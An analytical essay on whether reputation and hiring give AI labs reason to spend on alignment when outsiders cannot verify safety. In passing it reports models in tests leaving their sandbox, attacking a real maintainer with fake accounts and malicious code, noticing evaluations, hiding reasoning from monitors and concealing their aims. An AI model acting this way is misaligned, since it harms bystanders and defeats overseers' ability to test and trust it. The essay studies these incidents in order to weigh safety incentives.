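# Reputation and recruitment as motives for AI labs to spend on alignment

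## Why outsiders cannot check how safe an AI model is

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their alignment spending is the money, staff time and computing power they put into making their models reliably do what people intend. It pays for research into how a model comes to pursue an aim nobody gave it, training methods that might prevent that, testing before release, monitoring afterward, and sometimes a delay. Labs hope this will produce a model that stays within its limits even when it has the ability and opportunity to overstep them.

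People outside an AI lab cannot easily tell whether its model is safe. This matters because two private motives that might keep labs spending on alignment, a good reputation and the ability to hire researchers who care about safety, depend on what other people believe about the lab. A customer who prefers a careful lab, or a researcher who would take lower pay to work at one, first has to know which lab is careful.

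### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists classify goods by when the buyer finds out how good they are. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished search goods from experience goods. Buyers can judge a search good before paying, such as a shirt they can try on, but can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even afterwards. Car repair is an example, because when a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver never learns whether it would have run just as well with the old part.

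A mechanic can exploit a driver's ignorance by charging for work the car did not need or for work the mechanic never did. With AI, the worry is mostly about the second kind of cheating, in which a lab takes less care than it claims.

Few products fall wholly into one class. A company choosing an AI model can look up the price beforehand, and its staff will know within a week or two of using the model whether it writes decent code. But they can't learn from the price or from two weeks of use whether the model also has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous.

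### Two things called safety

People use the word "safety" for qualities of both the experience and the credence sort, and a good deal of confusion comes from that. One is everyday reliability. A model that invents legal citations, insults a shopper or gives bad advice does so in front of somebody, usually the person paying. That person complains or cancels, and the lab has an ordinary commercial reason to fix the fault. (Bad medical advice can take a while to come out as bad, so the line is not perfectly sharp.)

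The other is a low chance of severe failure. For example, in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone far outside a hacking exercise in which it was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software maintainer and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance. No real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

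Nine in 43 is not rare, but the test conditions were unusual. AISI had left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. An office using a related model to summarise contracts would have noticed nothing wrong. The failure surfaced in a government test and affected a bystander rather than a customer.

Buyers learn almost nothing about rare, severe failures from ordinary use. Suppose a careful lab's model fails severely once in a million tasks, and a careless lab's model fails ten times as often, once in a hundred thousand. Over ten thousand tasks, the chance of no severe failure is about 99% with the careful model and 90% with the careless one. If a customer initially thinks it is equally likely to have either model, a clean record over those tasks should raise its confidence that it has the careful one from 50% to only about 52%.

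A failure may also come to light long after the purchase, and the lab usually holds the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one search for such evidence in unusual detail. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing further of similar severity.

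No customer could have done any of this, and readers cannot check the account because it comes from the lab itself. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, but a lab that had searched less hard would have had less to disclose and would have looked safer to outsiders.

### Test awareness

A lab can run far more trials than any single customer. If it ran three million independent tests without a severe failure, it could say with 95% confidence that the rate of such failures is below one in a million. But this holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

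That assumption is now in doubt. An alignment evaluation puts a model in a staged situation, often one where it could cheat or escape human control, and records what it does. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only then, so the cars passed in the laboratory but polluted more on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model could similarly learn to behave well only during tests without anyone intending it, if its training happened to reward good conduct mainly in situations that look like tests.

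Still, to consider that a test may be under way is one thing and to act on it another. If Mythos 5.2 behaves equally well either way, the 96% is harmless. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, went through what Anthropic has published on this point. The lab's audit looks at a model's internal states for signs that it takes the situation for a test and that this shapes a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. What Anthropic barely estimates, cheema objects, is which way the choices went and by how much. The objection is fair, and it goes to the number an outsider would most want. (For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported private thoughts of a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's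 *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Different tests produced the 29% and the 96%, so the gap between them does not measure a trend.)

Even Anthropic and AISI, which are well placed to judge, disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. The improvement could come from better training, which would make the newer models safer, or from greater awareness of being tested, in which case they may only appear safer. AISI had already faced this problem with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither model spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed the models' behaviour.

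Testers have partial remedies. One is to make the test look like ordinary work, and models of late 2025 could not reliably tell the best simulated coding jobs from real ones. Another is to read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, but this is becoming less dependable. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for models AISI had tested earlier. It adds that OpenAI's own agents write noticeably less reasoning once they have been told that a monitor is watching. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the versions before it.

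Even the lab itself is unsure how safe its models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. After the cybersecurity incidents came out, the company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty after those disclosures, a reason the August risk report had already discussed. Old transcripts had shown the company that it knew less than it thought, though the models themselves had not become more dangerous. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) state more generally in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended.

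AI differs from the car repair in that the mechanic knows whether the old part was sound, while a lab can only estimate how safe its model is. The lab knows how much it spent, which tests it ran and which worries it overrode, but it could report all of this honestly and still be wrong about the model's safety.

### The problem as stated in 2019

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, anticipated some of the difficulty outsiders have in checking how safe an AI model is. It starts from the standard economics of product safety. Buyers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it or refuse it, so manufacturers have a financial reason to make their products safer. But Askell and colleagues point out that customers cannot directly evaluate aviation software, and will do no better with complex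 machine-learning models, whose decisions are notoriously hard to explain. If customers cannot tell which systems are riskier, they cannot offer less for them. They could wait to see which systems fail, but that would leave them and everyone else exposed in the meantime, and the failure may be irreversible.

Companies and regulators can also misjudge the risk, in their account. A company that is overconfident about its own system will spend too little on safety, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone, and a regulator that cannot measure the risk may be too strict or too lax. AI systems can also harm third parties. When a court buys a biased tool for predicting which defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer even though they had no say in the purchase. A footnote adds that a company can lose no more than it is able to pay. If a lab worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage,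 it could bear at most a tenth of the cost, and a lab that cared only about profit would consider only that share when weighing the danger.

Askell and colleagues assume that labs care only about profit in order to study a worst case. They do not believe this assumption, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. Their argument is conceptual, and the incidents of 2026 are better evidence than anything they had. The part about companies' own ignorance of how safe their models are has held up especially well. They attributed that ignorance to networks that are hard to interpret and to there being too many possible inputs to test. Models' ability to recognize when they are being tested now makes both problems worse. In 2026, economists built a formal model that explicitly treats AI as a credence good.

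### What each audience can observe

Customers can see how reliable a model is in everyday use. For everything else, they depend on published test scores, safety policies, news of incidents, and system cards (the long documents on a model's abilities and risks that labs issue at release). A large business can run its own tests, but it will test the tasks it cares about, and those tests are unlikely to reveal rare failures that harm strangers.

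Unlike most customers, investors may well learn how much a lab spends on alignment, because they can read its accounts and question its managers. But they can't judge from the amount how safe a model is, since the same sum can pay for work that makes the model safer or work that has no effect.

Governments with access can assess a model better than other outsiders because their testers can examine it before release, but they do not always have access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra that month. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked both labs later in September to keep their newest models from British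 testers until American officials had reviewed them. AISI received a pre-release Mythos 5.2 in time for its December findings, but it cannot guarantee consistent monitoring while its access depends on the lab's consent and another government's policy. Even with full access, testers have to deal with the possibility that a model may recognise the test.

Employees can judge a lab's care better than outsiders can, because they know which tests a deadline cut short and what happened to the colleague who objected. Even so, they can disagree. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that the company was trying its best. But he also put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and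 Jones quotes him as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

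## When reputation can pay for safety nobody can see

Most restaurants serve better food than they could get away with because they want diners to come back. Economists have worked out when that motive is strong enough to keep a seller honest. Their answer gives a rough measure of how much alignment spending a lab's reputation could justify when outsiders seldom find out whether the lab took care.

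### The repeated-sale argument

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what could make sellers keep their promises if no court would enforce them. They assumed that managers care only about money, not honesty for its own sake, and that buyers know which firm made each product and share information so freely that a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them by the next period.

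Even a market this well informed can fail. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, a firm earns nothing above its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It would earn more by making a cheap batch, selling it at the high-quality price and quitting. Buyers expect this, so they refuse to pay for quality and nobody supplies it. Klein and Leffler's remedy is a price above cost, which gives the seller a continuing extra profit. The present value of that profit (its worth today, counting later money for less) must exceed the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the extra profit to "protection money" that buyers pay.

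In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), Carl Shapiro reached much the same conclusion and added that the premium repays the cost of building a reputation. A new seller has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers trust it, and the later premium makes up for those early losses. So if an AI lab earns more because people think it is careful, it may only be recovering what it spent building that reputation.

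Both arguments start from experience goods. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a working-paper version of Shapiro's article, extends the analysis to attributes that are hard to detect even after purchase, and uses safety features as its example. If buyers are only half as likely to observe the true quality in any period, the premium has to be twice as large.

### How large the premium must be

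Suppose a careful lab earns a reputation premium of m each period, after paying for its care. If it skimps, it saves s each period and so earns m + s until outsiders find out, which happens with probability q each period. After that, its extra profit is zero for good. The lab values a dollar next period at δ dollars today, where the discount factor δ is less than one.

A lab that always takes care earns m for ever, which is worth

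m + δm + δ²m + … = m/(1 − δ).

A lab that skimps earns m + s now. With probability 1 − q it escapes discovery and faces the same prospects next period, so its value V satisfies V = m + s + δ(1 − q)V, which gives

V = (m + s)/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

Care pays if the first value is at least as large as the second. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

m ≥ s(1 − δ)/(δq).

The same condition can be written as s ≤ q × δm/(1 − δ). The lab's savings from skimping this period must be no more than the chance of discovery times the combined present value of all later premiums. With δ = 0.9, that value is nine times one period's premium.

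The table takes s = 6. Its last column uses a lower discount factor, for a reason that comes up below.

| Detection probability q | Average wait for discovery | Premium needed, δ = 0.9 | Premium needed, δ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 periods | 1.33 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 6.7 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 67 | 141 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any AI lab. If they are in millions of dollars and a period is a year, a lab with a 1% chance of discovery each year would need $67 million of extra profit a year before reputation alone made it worth spending $6 million on care.

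With the same managers and customers and a premium fixed at 10, the lab's choice can depend on q, the chance of discovery. When q is 0.1, care is worth 100 and skimping about 84, so the lab takes care. When q is 0.01, care is still worth 100 but skimping is worth about 147, so the lab skimps.

Delayed discovery also raises the premium needed. If discovery were certain but always came after ten years, the premium would have to be about 11, compared with 6.7 if there were a 10% chance of discovery each year. The average wait is ten years in both cases, but a lab facing the yearly chance might lose its premium early, and early losses count for more.

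The calculation assumes that the lab cares only about profit, expects to operate indefinitely, and knows both how much it saves by skimping and how likely it is to be discovered. It treats the premium, the saving and the detection probability as constant. It also assumes that customers pay more for a lab they believe is careful, and that they all leave for good once they learn otherwise. Finally, it assumes that the lab cannot come back under another name and that only a lab that skimps ever gets into trouble.

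Some of these are too pessimistic about reputation. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm with growing sales has more future profit to protect and so needs a smaller premium today. If the premium grew by 5% a year, the starting premium needed at q = 0.1 would fall from 6.7 to about 3.5. This applies to AI labs such as OpenAI, whose revenue rose from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, according to Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most advanced AI. A company with many products may also have more at stake than its AI sales, if customers who lose faith in one product buy less of the others. Google could then lose more from a scandal over Gemini than Gemini's own profits.

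Trout, reviewing the economic literature, reports that reputation does less to keep products safe as competition increases, whether because there are more firms or because their products become more alike. Either change makes it harder to charge a premium. Much safety research also costs the same whether a lab has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a lab with a small market share has less profit to pay for it.

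### A short future, a fatal disaster, a false alarm

A lab has less reason to protect its reputation if it might lose its future profits for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, such as a government ban on its product or a rival that makes it obsolete. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that such an event ends the market. A dollar of next year's profit is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 dollars today, and the premium needed slightly more than doubles, as the last column of the table shows.

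The argument fails if everyone knows exactly when the market will end. In the last period the seller has no later sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers, expecting this, pay only for minimum quality. The seller then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that this happens only when the end date is known. Buyers who know only that the firm will close some day can still rely on a premium, though a firm in its final period will occasionally cheat them.

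This matters for AI because some people in the industry talk as if the race will end. In 2019, Askell and colleagues called the case for a definitive endpoint speculative and thought companies might instead keep racing to stay ahead of one another. But a lab's behaviour depends on what its managers expect, as Trout argues. If they think the first company to build a sufficiently powerful AI will no longer need a good reputation, they believe they are close to the last period.

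Lack of money can have a similar effect. Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can go bankrupt from poor profits or from the cost of an accident. Firms that mainly fear an accident may take more care than usual, while those that mainly fear poor profits take less. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second group, because they are spending fast, and falling behind a competitor is a more immediate threat than a rare disaster.

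Some disasters would destroy the lab responsible. That prospect gives the lab a reason to take care, but only up to a limit, as with legal damages. With a premium of 10 and δ = 0.9, all the lab's future premiums are worth 90. That is the most it can lose in reputation, so it loses no more from a disaster that does 1,000 of damage than from one that does 100. And if legal claims would bankrupt the lab anyway, customers can't add to the punishment, because the lab has no reputation left to lose. Trout asks whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt a lab. On their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly have paid, while several start-ups plausibly could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the answer depended on whether investors would put in more money after the accident.

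Outsiders also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly condemn a careful lab with probability f each period, so that it too loses its premium for good. Care now offers less protection and a shorter future, and the condition becomes

m ≥ s(1 − δ(1 − f))/(δ(q − f)).

At q = 0.1, a 5% false-alarm rate raises the premium needed from 6.7 to about 19. If that rate is as high as q, no premium is large enough, because a careful lab is as likely to lose its reputation as a careless one.

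Even reasonable customers could treat a disclosure like Anthropic's, of the four incidents it found in its own records, as proof of carelessness. If they do, the labs that search hardest for such incidents may be the most likely to lose customers.

### When one lab's failure taints all of them

The argument so far assumes that each lab has its own reputation, but people may blame "AI" rather than the company whose model failed. Klein and Leffler note in a footnote that if buyers cannot tell which firm supplied a bad product, the whole industry loses future sales and quality declines.

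One company's misconduct can hurt its competitors even when buyers know who was at fault. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that after Volkswagen's emissions cheating came out in 2015, buyers valued the other German carmakers' cars at $2,057 less on average, and those carmakers' annual sales fell by 34.6%.

A shared reputation gives each firm a reason to rely on the care of others. Suppose five labs share a reputation, and each lab that skimps has a 10% chance per year of being discovered, which would end the premium for all five. With s = 6 and δ = 0.9 as before, and a premium of 4, each lab is worth 40 if all five take care. A lab that skimps while the others take care is worth about 53, so every lab is tempted to skimp. If all five do, each is worth about 21. No lab would then gain by returning to care on its own, because it would pay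 for that care and still lose its premium when another lab got caught.

A larger premium doesn't necessarily solve this. At a premium of 10 and this detection rate, a lab with its own reputation would take care whatever its rivals did. A lab with a shared reputation would take care if the other four did, but not if they all skimped. Its choice then depends on what it believes about its competitors as well as its customers.

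Trout gives arguments both for and against this distortion being serious in AI. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells the kind of insurance the paper discusses but did not fund the research.) One argument against is that consumers can see a fair amount of the everyday safety of competing products. Public rankings compare how often models make things up, and reviewers write at length about whose code works. Consumers do miss some harms, such as what happens to users' data, or the way a chatbot can slowly reinforce a user's delusions. Business customers have a harder time, because they may build a system deep into their operations without being able to foresee the consequences. But they can get some assurance from the labs' contractual guarantees and a young insurance market, so Trout hesitates to say that the market has failed them.

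Trout takes the opposite view of rare and severe accidents. No AI accident on that scale had happened when the paper appeared, so the evidence comes from other industries, mainly nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania brought a public and regulatory backlash against the whole American nuclear industry. Plant owners realised they were "hostages of each other". When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and damaging facts began to come out in court, other plant owners successfully pressed for a settlement.

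Nuclear operators also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators. Trout considers it an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself, though it was backed by the government's power to revoke licences. Since 1975 the law had obliged operators to share the cost of a major accident anywhere in the country, but that alone did not lead them to police one another, and they set up the institute only after an accident had happened. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which the labs set up themselves. Trout says it has a very long way to go before it could play the same role.

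The comparison with nuclear power is useful but probably overstates how much AI labs share a reputation among customers. A household in Pennsylvania could not change its electricity supplier in 1979, whereas a company that loses faith in one AI lab can often move to another within days. A rival might even gain from one lab's scandal. But if a government responded with a new law or a ban, it would probably apply to every lab, careful or not.

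It is also reasonable to judge the labs together because they build their models in similar ways. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first, when each would bear only part of the harm from a disaster it caused. The more closely the two systems' risks are related, the more one firm's failure reveals about the other's product, so customers could reasonably abandon both after a failure at one.

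Choi and colleagues find that this similarity can either delay or hasten release. If testing is not very informative, each firm may wait for the other's release to show whether the technology is safe. But when being first brings a lasting advantage, similar risks make a premature release more likely. A firm whose own system turns out safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too, and so expects competition, which makes a head start more valuable. They study the timing of release and do not model reputation, so this is a separate problem from the reliance on others' care in the five-lab example, and a lab could face both.

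### Which kinds of safety reputation can support

Reputation works best for everyday reliability, where q is close to one and even a small premium is enough. Trout expects competition to produce plenty of this kind of safety, and thinks a firm that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a substantial advantage. *Trust or Check?* (2026) applies the repeated-game reasoning to AI. In its model, users choose when to adopt a system and how often to check its outputs, and developers choose whether to build it safely. Stronger punishment of unsafe behaviour makes safe development more attractive in the long run, but checking outputs can't reveal faults that don't show up in them.

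Customers can still detect failures that are rare for each of them if they pool what they know. Over a billion tasks, a model that fails severely once in 100,000 will fail about 10,000 times, against about 1,000 for a model that fails once in a million. Reputation could give labs a reason to prevent such failures, provided that victims report them and someone traces them to the right model. Klein and Leffler assumed perfect communication among buyers and acknowledged that anything less raises the premium needed. Communication among AI customers is far from perfect, since a business may prefer to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure.

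Pooling does not help much with catastrophes. Suppose care costs 6 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, and that outsiders learn nothing about the lab's care until one happens. Even a careless lab will probably go more than 60 years without one. The premium needed is about 75, after using the false-alarm formula to account for the chance that a careful lab has a catastrophe too. Research on how to control models much more capable than today's has a similar problem, because outsiders can't tell for years whether it was any good.

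Reputation also depends on whether the people who discover a failure care about it. A factory's customers may not mind that it pollutes a river they don't live near. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies which broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as their legal penalties cost them, which leaves little or nothing to attribute to reputational damage. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed this result and found the same on average in more recent data. By contrast, *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) found that when companies deceive their own investors, the loss of reputation is more than seven and a half times the legal penalty.

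An AI model that harms strangers falls somewhere between these cases. A model that attacks somebody else's computer might one day attack its owner's, so customers have a selfish reason to take notice. People who buy paint have no such reason to care that the factory pollutes a river, because they can't judge the paint by the pollution. Whether AI customers do take notice is an empirical question. Their reason is also weaker when the harm comes from deliberate misuse, because a business has little to fear from a model that helps a stranger commit a crime, as long as the model works well for the business.

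Where reputation falls short, Klein and Leffler suggest that government standards may be a cheaper way to assure quality. Shapiro shows that a minimum standard lowers the premium needed for anything better, because a firm that cheats can't cut quality as far. In the worked example, a rule that halved what a lab could save by skimping would halve the premium, from 67 to 33 at a detection probability of 0.01. Raising the detection probability to 0.1 instead would cut the premium further, to 6.7.

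## What customers, investors and governments have rewarded

Nobody has measured how much more an AI lab earns when people think it is careful. The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, when Anthropic publicly lost a Pentagon contract because it would not give up two limits on how the military could use its models.

### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if the company refused, the Pentagon would end its contract and label it a national security risk. Amodei refused. On Friday 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's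 technology within six months. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. A few hours later OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million.

Consumers reacted over the weekend. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, recorded a 295% one-day jump in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app. Claude became the most popular iPhone app on Saturday and led on all phones in the US by Monday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% on Saturday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

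The percentages may overstate the size of the revolt. A 295% jump means nearly four times as many uninstalls as the day before. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day (a hypothetical figure), about four in a thousand would have deleted it on the day of the jump.

Claude had other advantages that month. It ranked 42nd in Apple's store before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting advertising in ChatGPT. It had been in the top ten since then, so most of its climb happened before the dispute came to a head. Some people who urged others to drop ChatGPT also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political group, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Programmers were rapidly taking up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. InterCapital's *Meet the father of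 Claude* puts the tool's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February.

None of this explains why Claude overtook ChatGPT on the weekend of OpenAI's deal, or why one-star reviews surged on the same day. The dispute almost certainly was what finally put Claude ahead, but it is much harder to say how many customers the dispute brought.

Those customers were rewarding a public refusal. They could see that Anthropic had turned the Pentagon down without knowing anything about how Claude works, so they didn't face the difficulty of checking a model's safety. The dispute also had little to do with alignment. Amodei did argue that today's systems are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's two limits concern what a customer may do with Claude, whereas alignment research concerns unintended behavior by Claude itself. A lab's decision to accept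 or refuse the Pentagon's terms therefore need not reflect how much it spends on alignment.

The two labs' terms may not have differed much. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and Axios described the limits that the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI as similar to Anthropic's. The exact wording could matter a great deal, since a clause that relies on existing law may permit more than a flat ban. But people were deleting ChatGPT within hours of the announcement, too soon to have compared the contracts.

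Not every expert thought Anthropic deserved the credit. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that years of hype from Anthropic had helped persuade the military to want the technology. Consumers don't seem to have held that against the company.

A download chart counts installs but doesn't show whether people still use the app a month later. Axios noted at the time that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear. Later revenue figures can't isolate the effect of the dispute, because they combine revenue from consumers and businesses and reflect everything else that happened. They do suggest that customers soon had other concerns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and considers this a weak quarter by Anthropic's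 standards. Mowshowitz attributes the weakness to disappointing models, worries about how long the company kept customers' data, and a strong release from OpenAI.

### What business customers want

Businesses that build products on a lab's model have a more direct reason than consumers to want it to behave well. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how this affects spending on safety when one lab supplies a model to several competing firms. It covers everyday failures that further training can reduce, such as bad advice and offensive language, but not catastrophic risks.

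In Tsoy's model the lab moves first, deciding how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model. Each firm adds as much safety training of its own as it finds worthwhile, and finally the firms compete for customers. The lab's training helps every firm, though less than training on the firm's own data would. If the lab uses n training examples and a firm adds k of its own, the firm's cost for each unit it sells is

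c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b measures how much accidents cost the firm, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ lies between zero and one. When ρ is one half, 100 of the lab's examples are worth ten of the firm's own.

Competition leads the firms to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm that cuts its costs takes sales from its rivals, and it ignores their loss when it decides how much to spend. If five firms sell fairly similar goods (0.5 on Tsoy's zero-to-one measure of similarity), a given cut in costs is worth 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry as a whole. If β is one, each firm wants about 1.5 times as much safety training as the industry would choose. That is still slightly too little if consumers' benefit from cheaper goods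 also counts, and the calculation leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

The lab, by contrast, may do too little safety training. It pays the full cost of its own training but negotiates fees after spending the money, and each firm pays only part of what the training is worth to it. Suppose the lab and each firm have equal bargaining power, ρ is a half, and the firms also do some training themselves. The lab then does a quarter of the training that would maximise combined profit if it charges a flat subscription, and less than a fifth in the five-firm market if it charges by how much text the model processes. The firms would all gain by jointly paying the lab to do more, but each bargains alone. The lab can instead do too much if the firms do no safety training of their own and compete fiercely, because it then collects a share of what each would pay to outdo the others.

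Tsoy's main analysis assumes that a lab loses no reputation and faces no lawsuits when its model misbehaves, so it understates labs' reasons to be careful. But it also assumes that a business using the model loses something when an accident happens. When a failure harms a stranger, or nobody traces it to the business, the business loses almost nothing and has almost no reason to pay to prevent it. Demand from businesses, like reputation, therefore mainly rewards everyday reliability.

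In the model, extra safety training never makes a product less useful, but the safeguards that labs put around their strongest models in 2026 sometimes did, and customers complained. The two leading labs responded differently in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking capabilities at first. It warned other users that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. Anthropic advertised that its updated Fable and Mythos models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity.

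A lab can interrupt customers less often without reducing safety. Suppose customers send a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter stops 90 of the dangerous ones but also interrupts 10,000 harmless ones. The lab could cut the mistaken interruptions by 85%, to 1,500, either by building a better filter that still stops 90 dangerous requests or by relaxing the old one so that it stops only 60. Customers would see 8,500 fewer mistaken interruptions either way, and would have no way of noticing the 30 additional dangerous requests that the relaxed filter let through.

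These announcements show that business buyers complain about safeguards that get in their way, and that a lab will advertise loosening them. They do not establish that OpenAI had become the more careful lab. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to reassure governments and investors. OpenAI had particular reason to sound sober, because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic was loosening safeguards that had been strict enough to annoy its customers.

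Sometimes this pressure leads to a better safeguard. Anthropic at first required businesses to let it store their data so that it could watch for misuse. In September it introduced a way to monitor use without storing the data, much like a system OpenAI had recently previewed. If the new method catches as much misuse as the old one, customers' complaints will have led to a safeguard that works as well and asks less of them.

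Some businesses may also pay for safety itself. InterCapital, a finance site, attributes Claude's appeal in regulated industries partly to Anthropic's legal structure and its steady publication of safety research. A bank or hospital might well prefer a supplier it can defend to its own regulator. Anthropic's reputation would then be winning it business, but InterCapital's summary of the company's selling points is weak evidence that this happens.

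### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus that describes its business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Some of the warnings are unlike anything in an ordinary prospectus. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and discloses its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out a less dramatic passage that matters more for judging the company. Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and the company says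 that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The models also write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research.

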